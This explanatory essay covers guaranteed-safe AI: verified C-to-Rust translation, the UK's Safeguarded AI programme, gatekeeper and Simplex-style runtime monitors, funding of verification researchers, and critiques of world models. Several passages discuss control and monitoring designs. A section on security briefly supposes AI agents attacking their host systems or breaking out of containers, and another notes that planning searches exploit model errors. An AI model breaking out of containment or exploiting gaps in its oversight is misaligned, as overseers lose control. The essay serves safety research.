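- **Specification:** everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also do.
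- **World model:** a mathematical description of what each instruction does to memory, with descriptions of library functions such as sorting. C and Rust have no common description, so the team compiles both programs into an intermediate language that the two compilers share.
- **AI system:** a language model that translates the program.
- **Verifier:** the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. AI agents write the proof, but nobody has to trust them because Rocq checks it.

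C stores the list as a bare block of memory, while Rust stores it with a record of its length. The proof therefore treats both as the same abstract list and follows the two programs step by step.

Kim and colleagues proved 486 of 519 translations correct and found three that were wrong. The work took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 per translation on average. The proofs cover all possible runs, which no test could do. But most of the programs came from a benchmark suite and had a single public function each, and the proofs rely on ordinary compilers to turn the intermediate language into machine code correctly.

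The specification works well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, but a faithful translation can also preserve an old bug. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translated small programs that run inside the Linux kernel into Rust, and proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent to the originals. One original copied 4,096 bytes of memory for every filename, regardless of its length, and exposed about 4 kilobytes of private system memory each time. To be proved exactly equivalent, the Rust version would have had to leak the same data.

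Dasu and colleagues therefore added rules that any correct program of this type should obey, such as filling in every byte before publishing it. They found nine real bugs this way, and the programs' developers have fixed eight. They say their method can't check that a program does what its author intended without a specification of what the program is for.

### Medicine and the climate

For medical diagnosis, Dalrymple and colleagues specify that the system should "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment. The world model is "a model of the human body" and one of environmental factors. Neither requirement meets their own definition of a specification, which must assign a number to each policy and world model. "It sends home at most one in a thousand patients who are having a heart attack" would meet it. But a system that admits everyone to hospital would pass, so the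 specification also needs a limit on unnecessary admissions, and someone has to decide how to weigh those against missed heart attacks.

The world model is harder still. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Goldhaber says that a world model built from the biology he learned in school would support only a very weak guarantee. Experts could do much better, though he expects large uncertainties to remain. Ammann describes the opposite problem for a system that screens new chemicals. A crude but cautious model of toxicity would always give an uncertain result, so the only safe advice would be to make none of them.

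In the climate example, an AI system must design geoengineering that "verifiably" stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. If the only evidence for the model were its record of correct predictions, a 99% guarantee for 50 years would need a record of about 15,000 years. Car makers can collect driving data from thousands of vehicles at once, but there is only one Earth to observe. Physics provides a good deal of other evidence about the climate, but much less about how ecosystems or governments would respond.

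Ammann says in the same interview that the framework isn't meant to produce a verifiably safe chatbot. Goldhaber agrees, but adds "not yet". He would begin with power grids and software, where models and specifications are easier to write, and extend the method from there. By then, Dalrymple was preparing a government programme to try the framework.

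## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme as first designed (2024–2025)

In February 2024, three months before the joint paper appeared, Dalrymple (2024) published *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a four-year ARIA programme. Dalrymple promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. An AI system with a mathematical guarantee would have to outperform existing operations in that field and cope better with shocks, and its full deployment would have to be worth billions of pounds.

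Dalrymple wanted to refute three common claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet such a specification can't compete economically, and that nobody would use it even if it could compete. The programme had one technical area for each claim.

### The strategic bet

A developer who accepts limits on powerful AI may lose to a rival who doesn't. Dalrymple modelled this as a two-player game. Each player can use its most powerful AI freely, or show restraint by using it only inside systems with guarantees until the dangerous period is over.

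He assumed that free use has a 50% chance of a catastrophic accident, which is worth 0 to everyone, and that restraint has a 0.6% chance. A player who wins the race with unrestricted AI and avoids an accident gets 1, and the loser gets 0.1. Restraint lasts ten years and earns about 17% of what unrestricted AI would earn in that time. A player who shows restraint alone has a 5% chance of winning. These are the first player's average payoffs:

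| | Rival shows restraint | Rival uses AI freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shows restraint** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player uses AI freely** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Restraint is the better choice only if the rival also shows restraint. On these figures, a player should choose it only if it is at least 57% sure that the rival will too. Dalrymple hoped the programme would give players this confidence by creating a scientific consensus that the guaranteed route was feasible, would be profitable enough and would take less than 15 years. Rivals could check each other's certificates with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

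By his formulas, mutual restraint would remain stable for a delay of up to about 13 years even if restraint earned nothing, and up to about 17 years if it earned 17%. Speed therefore matters more than revenue in this model, although ARIA designed the trials mainly to show economic value.

The assumed risk of an accident matters even more. In Dalrymple's model, a player that thinks unrestricted use has less than about a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe does better by abandoning restraint when its rival keeps to it. The companies and governments that worry least about AI therefore have no reason to join. Dalrymple assumed a 50% risk, which he chose as a "minimally confident" figure and did not estimate from evidence.

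### From world model to running system

Dalrymple calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI system to decide which power stations and batteries to use. As in Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, people first write a world model and a specification with help from AI assistants, which draft parts of the model from conversations, scientific papers and measurements. People review every change in a version-control system.

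Dalrymple would limit these assistants to roughly human ability, presumably so that people can follow what they write. The controller and the AI that searches for proofs could both be far more capable than people, because a small verified program checks the result.

One of his example specifications limits the chance that someone suffers harm with the AI in control who would not have suffered it if the AI had done nothing:

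$$P(\text{harm with the AI, but none if it does nothing})<10^{-4}$$

This would work badly for the grid. If nobody balanced supply and demand, there would be a blackout anyway, so the specification would ignore the harm from a blackout that the AI caused. Comparing the AI with the present operators would be better. The measured harm depends heavily on the choice of default, as it does under the 2024 paper's definition.

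Next, a training program adjusts the controller while another AI looks for a proof that it meets the specification. The proof must cover a whole family $I$ of starting conditions, which may be infinite:

$$\text{for every } C\in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe outcome}\mid C)\le p$$

Here $C$ might describe the weather, the demand and which power lines are out of service. A proof could divide these conditions into finitely many bounded regions and use a numerical certificate, such as the score for the water tank, to show that the requirement holds in each. If the checker finds a region where the requirement fails, the training program can use that region as a new example.

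Once the controller is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the assumptions in the proof. Dalrymple also suggests a version of the Simplex design in which, before each action by the main controller, a fast verifier checks that the simple backup could still make the system safe afterwards.

In the braking-car example, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. With an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the verifier lets the main controller continue for one more second, because the car will then have 30 metres left. At 30 metres it does not, since another second would leave only 10. The backup brakes immediately and stops the car with 5 metres to spare. The verifier had confirmed one second earlier that this would work. The car also brakes if the verifier runs out of time on a later check, so a slow verifier reduces performance but not safety.

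A grid has no such easy fallback. Shutting it down causes the harm its operators are trying to prevent, so the backup would have to be able to run the grid, even if less efficiently.

### One language for many kinds of model

A model of the grid has to combine several kinds of behaviour. A circuit breaker is either open or closed, while a battery charges continuously. Wind varies at random, with probabilities that engineers can estimate. They may have no basis for assigning a probability to what a saboteur will do, so the model should leave that undetermined.

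Existing modelling languages usually handle only some of these. Dalrymple listed more than a dozen that he wanted to combine, from differential equations to the probabilistic programs that include language models. He also wanted models from different fields to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. The language would provide ways of building models without fixing in advance what kinds of things the world contains.

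Randomness and undetermined choice are awkward to combine. Suppose a model includes a fair coin flip and a person who writes down "heads" or "tails", but doesn't specify how the person chooses. If the person writes before the flip, the two match with a probability of exactly one half, but if the person writes after seeing the coin, the two may match every time. The language therefore has to represent the order of events, even when the modeller thinks of them as independent.

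Dalrymple started by representing uncertainty as sets of probability distributions, as the 2024 paper's world models do. He noted that theorists of probabilistic programs and the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had independently developed much the same mathematical structure.

To join the models, he turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures map to one another and combine. Suppose one team describes a power station with differential equations, another describes its repair crew with a table of probabilities, and both want to translate their models into the common language. The translation is reliable only if translating the joined model gives the same result as translating each model and then joining them. Category theory provides general rules for this, so nobody has to work them out again for each pair of languages.

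Dalrymple also hoped to assemble a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts, though he listed this as an open question. Contracts between components, which the Berkeley group had proposed for cars, have the same purpose.

### How ARIA planned to spend the money

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, nearly half of which have category theory or one of its tools in the title. Together they were to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Software teams would then build a working version, with a budget of £14.2 million according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). The largest award, £18 million according to ARIA (2025), was for one non-profit to do all the machine learning.

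| Part | What it had to produce | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical definitions of models, specifications and certificates | 22 projects |
| Software and interfaces | A proof checker, version control and tools for experts | £14.2 million for 3–6 teams |
| Social and legal research | Ways to choose specifications and govern their use | Six teams |
| Machine learning | AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £18 million for one organisation |
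| Trials, first phase | Requirements, data and test problems | £5.4 million for about ten teams |
| Trials, second phase | A proof of concept, then a usable product | £8.2–8.4 million for 2–4 teams |

The listed amounts leave about £13 million of the £59 million for everything else.

ARIA wanted the theory and software to be open, partly so that countries or companies could check each other's certificates. The machine-learning work would stay secret by default. Someone with a harmful specification could also use a method that trains AI to meet any specification, and Dalrymple expected misuse to become substantially easier if the work succeeded. He therefore wanted a board whose only mission was to ensure that the benefits of any release clearly exceeded the risks.

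When Dalrymple revised the thesis, he also relaxed the standard for a guarantee. The machine-learning team could now use the weaker, asymptotic estimates that the 2024 paper's definition also accepts, provided it also searched for failures. This made level 7 on that paper's scale of verifiers acceptable. ARIA cancelled the award in late 2025, before the organisation could try this approach.

### What the trials produced

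ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for trial teams, suggested fields including energy, supply chains, telecommunications and clinical trials. ARIA looked for problems that scientists already understood and that were hard mainly because they had many interacting parts. Each problem also needed an existing method for comparison. ARIA left verified software for a separate call, on the grounds that people in AI already considered it possible and valuable. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using a safeguarded system in its daily work by 2028.

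In the more modest first phase, teams were to write models and specifications by hand, find data and identify customers. They would get the programme's own AI tools only in the second phase, which ARIA cancelled while letting existing projects finish. No team was due to build a certified controller by the end of the first phase, so the lack of one is weak evidence against the method. Without one, the trials also never tested whether guarantees are economically worthwhile.

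Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. The most detailed public account comes from the software company HASH, which studied how medicines reach patients for *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. HASH held more than 100 interviews in 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. It built a library of supply-chain processes, worked with Oxford and other ARIA teams to turn them into mathematical models, and described six possible uses.

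In one of these, an AI system monitors a refrigerated shipment of medicine and may reroute it or pause it in cold storage before it gets too warm. HASH's safety requirements include never recommending an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach, and always detecting a breach correctly. The first would rule out a faster but slightly warmer route even if a hospital were about to run out of the medicine. The second depends on the thermometers as well as the controller. Neither requirement includes an acceptable probability of failure, so both would need more work before a verifier could use them.

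The interviews revealed more basic obstacles. Companies often lacked usable data, suppliers might refuse to share theirs, and experts hadn't written down important rules they knew. Many interviewees didn't want full automation in the near term. HASH concluded that companies would probably begin with tools that monitor and predict, and let AI act on its own only after several more steps.

One practical product is Petrinaut, an open-source library for a type of model called a Petri net. In a notebook published by Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, gives the example of a token representing a batch of vaccine. The token moves in discrete steps between places such as a vehicle, a warehouse and quarantine, while its temperature and remaining shelf life change continuously and partly at random. This combination covers much of what Dalrymple wanted from the language, though his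 thesis had left open how to add undetermined behaviour to such models.

HASH planned pilots with companies for 2026. In June of that year, Vilkinsons said in ARIA's *HASH* (2026) that real-world applications were still the goal for the next year. HASH has published no results from a guaranteed controller in use.

Oxford led two of the other projects. SAGEflex aimed to coordinate large numbers of home batteries, heat pumps and other devices so that they could help balance the grid. Its main published result is a training method, which Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested in *GradMAP* by simulating 1,000 devices on a standard test network with 123 connection points. Each device has its own neural network and acts only on local measurements, without communicating with the others. During training, a physical model of the grid calculates how the devices' actions affect voltages, and the method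 adjusts the neural networks to reduce any breach of the voltage limits.

Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, three to five times faster than comparable methods. On simulated cases not seen in training, the method had among the lowest costs and fewest violations. This is useful engineering, but these test results don't certify the method. A certificate would have to bound the chance of a violation under every pattern of demand and sunshine that the model allows. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists one other main output, a demonstration that data centres could help stabilise the grid by quickly changing their processors' power use. The demonstration relies on reinforcement learning, and the team lists no certified controller.

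The second Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, was closer to traditional verification. They planned to build probabilistic models of automated business processes and analyse them with PRISM, an established model checker, to obtain quantitative guarantees. They do not appear to have published any results from the trial.

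## Which verification researchers came into AI safety, and how

Parker had worked on PRISM for over twenty years when ARIA funded his project with Yoshida. Verification researchers like him may have changed what they worked on when they came into AI safety, or AI safety funders may have started paying for work that was already under way. Nobody has followed a group of these researchers over time, so the evidence has to come from author lists, grant lists and a few careers.

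### The authors of the 2024 paper

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" has 17 authors from several fields. Sorting them by field takes some judgement, because many have worked in more than one.

| Earlier field | Authors |
|---|---|
| Verification, control and logic | Abate, Barrett, Halpern, Seshia, Wing, Zhao |
| AI safety | Ammann, Dalrymple, Goldhaber, Omohundro, Skalse, Tegmark |
| Machine learning and AI in general | Bengio, Russell, Szegedy |
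| Cognitive science | Tan, Tenenbaum |

On a stricter count, only Abate, Barrett, Seshia and Wing are verification researchers. Joseph Halpern is a logician who studies knowledge and causation, and Ding Zhao works on the safety of self-driving cars. Some of the AI safety group had also come from other fields. Tegmark used to be a cosmologist, and ARIA describes Dalrymple as a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter.

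The four people who led the drafting and coordination all came from AI safety. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI says the scientists at the Berkeley meeting behind the paper had "independently converged" on the approach. The dates support this for the verification researchers, since Seshia had set out his programme in 2016 and Wing had published hers in 2021. In 2024 they joined a coalition that described their existing work as one branch of a larger approach.

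### ARIA's theory projects

ARIA's theory grants provide a larger sample. ARIA lists the 22 projects with their leaders, and most of the titles name a method.

| Main method or field | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 9 | "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", Pisa |
| Verification and certificates | 6 | "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", Birmingham |
| Concurrency, the theory of systems whose parts run at the same time | 3 | "Event Structures as World Models", Bristol |
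| Probabilistic programming | 2 | "Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs", Kent |
| Complex systems | 1 | "A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models", Sussex |
| AI safety | 1 | "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience |

A few projects could go in either of two rows. Sam Staton's project at Oxford, for example, uses category theory to study probability, and he also works on probabilistic programming. Vanessa Kosoy's is the only project whose leader came from AI safety. ARIA brought in outsiders, but it recruited more category theorists than verification researchers, which makes sense given that Dalrymple wanted a new modelling language first.

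ARIA had been reading the verification literature before it awarded any grants. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, ARIA's founding document for this area, cites surveys and papers on probabilistic model checking and on building controllers with guarantees, including two co-written by Abate and another co-written by Parker. It also cites OpenAI's announcement of its "superalignment" project and a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. So ARIA was looking for people who already had the methods, and it supplied the AI safety motive itself.

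Some of the money went to people without university posts. David Corfield and Matteo Capucci are independent researchers, and Stefano Gogioso's project is at a company, Hashberg.

In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed seven of the first 18 theory projects on the list as closed, including Kosoy's, and 11 as active, including Abate's and Giacobbe's. A closed project may have reached its planned end, so these counts don't measure success.

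### What changed in their research

Clark Barrett built SMT solvers before he worked on Reluplex, which extended their methods to neural networks in 2017. The kind of question was familiar, though neural networks were a new subject for such solvers. Barrett later co-directed the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which opened in 2018. He began working on neural networks before both ARIA's programme and the American one described below.

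Seshia came to AI safety even earlier, with the 2016 paper on verified AI, and his list of challenges was recognisably the same in 2022. The 2024 joint paper addresses a different danger: it treats the AI system as a possible adversary, whereas Seshia's own examples concerned cameras and controllers that make mistakes.

Abate and Mirco Giacobbe changed their research the least when they came into AI safety. Abate's 2017 error bound with Bian anticipated the 2024 paper's formula for errors in a world model, and in 2020 he and Giacobbe were both on the team that learned Lyapunov functions. ARIA then funded each of them to work on certificates. Giacobbe's project extends certificates to temporal logic, which can express more complicated requirements than "the tank never overflows", such as "whenever the level reaches 8, it later returns to 5". Verification researchers would have wanted that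 extension even if nobody had worried about advanced AI. Abate's project, "Formal certification of AI agents in the world", has a more ambitious title but belongs to the same line of work.

All four changed subject between about 2016 and 2020, from ordinary programs and physical systems to learned components. Later, the main changes were in who funded them and how they described the purpose of their work. This reading is based on their best-known papers and grants, and a full count of their publications could show a larger shift.

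Other grantees give reasons from their own fields. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the Oxford project on home batteries and heat pumps, told the University of Oxford that power companies wouldn't adopt this kind of AI without safety guarantees, which he hoped would speed up decarbonisation and lower energy bills. In his *Research Statement*, Ravi Mangal of Colorado State University starts from the fact that neural networks are used in transport, healthcare and finance and can fail when an input changes slightly. These are good reasons to want guarantees, but they don't depend on AI becoming much more capable.

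Agustín Martinez Suñé changed his research question more than the senior researchers changed theirs. He wrote his doctorate in Buenos Aires on verifying distributed systems, which run across many computers. He then began SafePlanBench, a test of whether language models follow safety rules when they plan, with Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of the 2024 authors. In the test, a robot moves objects between rooms, and a program varies the number of objects, rooms and rules. Martinez Suñé said the aim was to use a rule's mathematical complexity to predict how often a leading model would break it. He raised $1,975 through the crowdfunding site Manifund and spent most of it on computing, particularly access to language models.

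The project ended up somewhere else. ARIA took it on as a small exploratory project, and its main published result, *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, gives proofs about controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The water tank shows why a value function might serve as a certificate. Let the value of a level be the chance that the tank eventually overflows from there, which is about 0.9% at level 1, 2.2% at level 2 and 4.2% at level 3. Starting from level 2, the average value a minute later is

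$$0.6\times0.9\%+0.4\times4.2\%\approx2.2\%$$

The value stays the same on average, and a certificate's score can too. Reinforcement learning often already trains a value function, so it might provide a certificate with little extra work, but the trained function is only approximate and still needs checking.

This idea concerns controllers, although the project began with language models. Martinez Suñé says he is now extending the work to language-model agents. He has also joined ARIA's staff as the programme's science and technology lead.

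Kathleen Fisher has the most influential position of anyone who came from verification. She started HACMS at DARPA, co-wrote the 2017 survey of it, and is now ARIA's chief executive.

### American money with a philanthropic partner

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, offered $20 million over two years for research on safe systems with learned components. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research, contributed $5 million and classed the grant under risks from advanced AI.

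NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) aimed to "create a community of researchers" who would combine the design of learning-enabled systems with rigorous reasoning about their safety. The call used the language of both fields, listing crashes and prediction errors as bad behaviour alongside "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in AI safety. NSF accepted that it might be impossible to prove a learned component safe for every possible input, and allowed evidence from realistic but pessimistic tests.

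Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the whole system and identify the assumptions it relied on about the system's surroundings. A team working on the braking car might have written that the car stops before any stationary obstacle, provided the road allows a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. It would then have had to test the claim in simulations, prototypes and a working system. NSF returned applications for awards above $800,000 without review if they didn't include an experiment on an actual learned system. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

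NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. One team, at Illinois and South Carolina, is updating the Simplex design. Another, at the University of Pennsylvania, brings together specialists in formal methods, robotics and reinforcement learning. Only two projects focus on generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and Illinois. None of NSF's short summaries mentions a system that deceives the people testing it.

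Open Philanthropy was worried about advanced AI, but the programme it supported mostly funded the kind of research that verification and control specialists already did. Some of that research may apply to more capable systems. But a funder who wanted these specialists to study a topic such as deception would have needed to ask for it more directly.

### Fellowships and new organisations

Martinez Suñé also helps run AISAR, a fellowship in Buenos Aires that pays and mentors new AI safety researchers for six months. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* calls it the region's closest thing to a structured route from curious undergraduate to first paper. *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, a fundraising appeal by the local AI safety group BAISH, reports six scholars in the second half of 2025 and places for 15 in the next round. AISAR is an example of how one researcher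 who moves into AI safety can bring in others, though most of its scholars may never write a formal proof because it covers technical AI safety in general.

HASH, a software company, came into AI safety through its contract for ARIA's trials. Atlas Computing, a non-profit, develops tools for writing specifications, work that few universities would reward as research.

A similar movement has begun in cryptography. Cryptographers and other researchers founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to develop precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that satisfy them. Its founders argue that cryptography has already done this for concepts that once seemed vague. In the standard definition of secret communication, for example, an eavesdropper chooses two messages of equal length, sees an encrypted copy of one, and must guess which it is. The encryption is secure if no eavesdropper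 with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance. This definition doesn't require specifying what the messages mean or what harm their disclosure would do.

### How many people

In a 2025 review of technical AI safety, the consultancy Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time researchers worked on guaranteed-safe AI. It estimated more than 500 for "iterative alignment", which adjusts a language model's behaviour after its initial training.

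These figures are rough. Arb's reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The lower limit for guaranteed-safe AI looks too low, because ARIA's 22 theory projects would exceed it even if each had only one half-time researcher. The upper limit depends on whom one counts. Of the six individuals Arb names, only Abate comes from verification, and the list leaves out Seshia, Barrett, Wing and Giacobbe. Yet the outputs Arb lists include an NSF workshop report on the science of safe AI by five researchers, including the verification specialists Rajeev Alur and Corina Păsăreanu. Arb also leaves out security, where verification researchers have some of their strongest results.

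*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) searched six databases for work on formally verifying the plans of language-model agents and found 38 relevant studies from 2022 to 2026. That is a small literature for such a prominent technology, so if many verification researchers have moved into AI safety, most of them are working on other problems.

To measure movement into AI safety properly, someone could compare the 2020 and 2026 work of everyone who published at a leading verification conference in 2020. Grant lists can't replace this because they leave out unsuccessful applicants and people who tried AI safety and went back to their old field. They also don't show what the successful applicants would have done without the money. For example, Abate and Giacobbe might well have developed the same certificates with a grant from somewhere else.

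### Methods intact, or a fresh start

A funder who wants more work on guarantees can recruit established researchers and let them keep their methods. These researchers bring years of training and students who are learning the same skills. They also have standing in the field; Wing, for instance, once headed the NSF directorate that later ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

Their habit of disclosing the limits of their work may be even more valuable. The seL4 team publishes a list of what its proofs assume, and the organisers of the neural-network verification competition publish the number of wrong answers each tool gives. AI developers may be tempted to treat a good test result as proof of safety, so people who routinely state their assumptions would be useful even if they never proved anything about a language model.

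The worry is that these researchers will choose problems that suit their tools. Certificates work well for a tank or a pendulum, so certificate specialists will look for more systems like those. NSF's 11 projects and the change of direction in SafePlanBench fit this pattern. Peer review and academic careers probably encourage it too, since a proof about a small controller is publishable and a failed attempt to define deception usually isn't.

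People disagree about whether work on software security counts as AI safety. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader welcomed better software security but wrote that "it's not really an AI safety agenda". The answer depends on what people expect AI systems to do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that AI agents might attack weaknesses in the systems they run on, and ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Omohundro's reasoning about infrastructure applies to an agent that tries to break out of its container, so in that case the security problem that verification researchers already worked on is also an AI safety problem. But a proof about the container doesn't help when an agent does harm through actions it has permission to take.

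RESI offers a middle course, in which researchers keep their way of working but leave their old problems behind. Its founders expect some attempts to end in impossibility results, which would show that the problem needs restating. This approach seems a better use of outside expertise than asking a specialist in certificates to become an ordinary AI safety researcher. But verification researchers who work on an AI agent's conduct usually have to describe the world around the agent, whereas cryptographers could define secrecy without describing anything outside the channel.

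## Whether a proof about a model holds in an open world

A proof that a tank won't overflow relies on a description of the tank, which may be wrong. The central dispute about guaranteed-safe AI is how much such a proof is worth.

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson says he expects proofs about AI to apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Nora Ammann quotes the essay at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's example is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover down to the surface of Mars. The guarantee was only that the onboard software would run as designed, without failures caused by bugs. Nobody had proved anything about the physical process of landing, or even that the program would keep working after a short circuit or with a defective transistor. Dickson also points out that predictions require initial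 conditions as well as rules, so someone has to measure the relevant parts of the world in enough detail.

Verification researchers would agree about the lander. The seL4 team lists working hardware among its assumptions, and HACMS excluded physical attacks from its threat model. It is harder to know what to do when nobody can list every assumption.

### What a classical proof takes for granted

The proof about the water tank relied on four assumptions that verifiers usually make. Each can fail in an open environment, or when a network has learned the world model from data.

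| Assumption | In the tank | In an open environment | With a learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller knows all the relevant variables | Only the water level matters | Leaves block the outlet, and the model has no variable for leaves | The network has formed its own variables, and nobody knows what they omit |
| The possible behaviours form a closed list | The level moves by one each minute | A pressure surge raises it by three | The training data contain no surge, so the network predicts an ordinary minute |
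| The dynamics stay fixed | The level rises with probability 0.4 | Demand changes, and the probability drifts to 0.5 | The network goes on predicting 0.4 until someone retrains it |
| The controller can observe the state | The gauge shows the true level | The gauge sticks | The network infers the level from a camera image and gets it wrong |

Even the newer methods that train a network as the certificate mostly keep these assumptions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a solver that checks the certificate using "full knowledge of the models". If the model is itself a trained network, full access to its parameters can still provide little information about the tank.

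Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, has worked on this problem for years under the name "open world". In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), he describes such a world as containing unknown failure modes and novel categories and behaviours. In the first two rows of the table, the model cannot represent what goes wrong, and only the third row concerns getting a number right.

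### A search that finds the model's mistakes

A search for the best plan can pick out these errors, as with the gate plans at the dam. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a theorem about this. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A model is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_{\text{world}}(\pi)>J_{\text{world}}(\pi')\quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi')>J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

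Suppose the town can choose between two controllers for its tank. With the first, the level rises with probability 0.4 in the model but 0.5 in reality. With the second, the probability is 0.42 in both. The modelled risk of overflow is 2.2% for the first controller and 3.7% for the second, so a search picks the first, even though its real risk is 20%.

According to the theorem, this kind of reversal is almost unavoidable when an AI system can vary its policy freely. The only exceptions are models that rank every pair of policies exactly as the world does, and cases where all the policies score the same. Restricting the system to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that reversals are avoided. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore relaxes the requirement by a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the system can plan if a model is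 to meet the relaxed requirement.

The theorem shows that reversals exist, but many of them may be too small to matter. It also concerns models used to rank policies, whereas the guaranteed-safe framework uses a model to limit a policy's risk. If the model over-approximates the world, meaning that it allows everything the world can do, then any policy verified to have at most a 10% risk in the model has a true risk of at most 10%, however hard the AI searched for it. That limit holds even if the model ranks policies wrongly. But if the model leaves something out, the search may well find a policy that exploits the omission, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on whether the model really is an over-approximation.

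### A wider model for the tank

Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a model can be accurate without being exact if it over-approximates. By that standard, the original tank proof was too exact, because it set the chance of a rise at exactly 0.4 and bounded the risk of overflow at 0.039. If the true chance is 0.5, the true risk is 0.2, about five times the bound, so the bound is wrong about the real tank even though the algebra is right.

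Suppose the engineers had said only that the chance lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5, and may vary from minute to minute. The score $V(x)=x$, which gave a loose limit of 0.2 when the chance was exactly 0.4, still works, because the level never rises on average. The same limit therefore holds for the whole range. If the range extends to 0.6, no proof can do better than

$$\frac{1-(2/3)^2}{1-(2/3)^{10}}\approx0.57$$

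because that is the true risk when the chance is always 0.6.

| Chance of a rise that the model allows | Proved limit on overflow | If the true chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.4 | 0.039 | False, since the risk is 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 | True |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.57 | True, but useless |

Both sides can find support in the table. The second row is the kind of sound statement that Ammann wants. The third shows that a little extra caution is enough to ruin such a statement.

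The same approach answers much of Dickson's point about initial conditions. Suppose a poor gauge shows only that the tank starts between level 1 and level 3. The proof then has to cover level 3, and for a chance of up to 0.5, the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Incomplete measurements weaken the guarantee but don't destroy it. However, engineers can only set a range for a quantity they have thought of, such as the tank's starting level.

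Ammann also gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained entirely in simulation. Its designers found the soft rubber of the bat hardest to model, and replaced it with three imaginary springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound, and without one they are not an over-approximation. Losing a few points to modelling errors is acceptable in table tennis, but a safety case requires a limit on how large those errors can be.

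### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model, a specification and a verifier don't solve the original problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, which is complicated and partly unknown. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what might go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

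Moving the problem sometimes makes it easier to solve. For the tank, the question changes from whether the neural network is safe to whether the chance of a rise is at most 0.5. An engineer can answer the second question with about 370 one-minute readings, which would estimate the chance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, as long as conditions stay the same. There is no comparable measurement for how a country will respond to an AI system's economic advice, so moving the problem helps very little in that case.

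Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that a doubtful model gives a visibly weak guarantee. They also note that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

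This second argument proves less than its proponents need. The AI's knowledge may sit in billions of numerical weights that nobody can audit. The AI can also correct its plan as it goes. And it needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to limit everything that might follow from a plan.

Steve Omohundro answers in the comments under Ammann's essay that engineers can design things to suit their models. Chip makers follow design rules that keep their products within the range where simple models work, and other engineers have similar methods. This is a good reason to expect success with things people build. It applies much less to an AI system that trades, negotiates or writes to strangers, because such a system deals mostly with things that nobody designed to fit a simple model.

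Ammann accepts a limit of this sort. She thinks the approach best suits fields with a solid scientific basis and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains, and doesn't think it will work where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complains in the same comments that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, and about current and near-future AI to argue that it is necessary, though he allows that the two arguments often come from different people. He also calls it "risible" to think that useful over-approximations are feasible, and says he would love to see a demonstration. ARIA's programme might have supplied one, but by late 2026 it had produced no certified controller.

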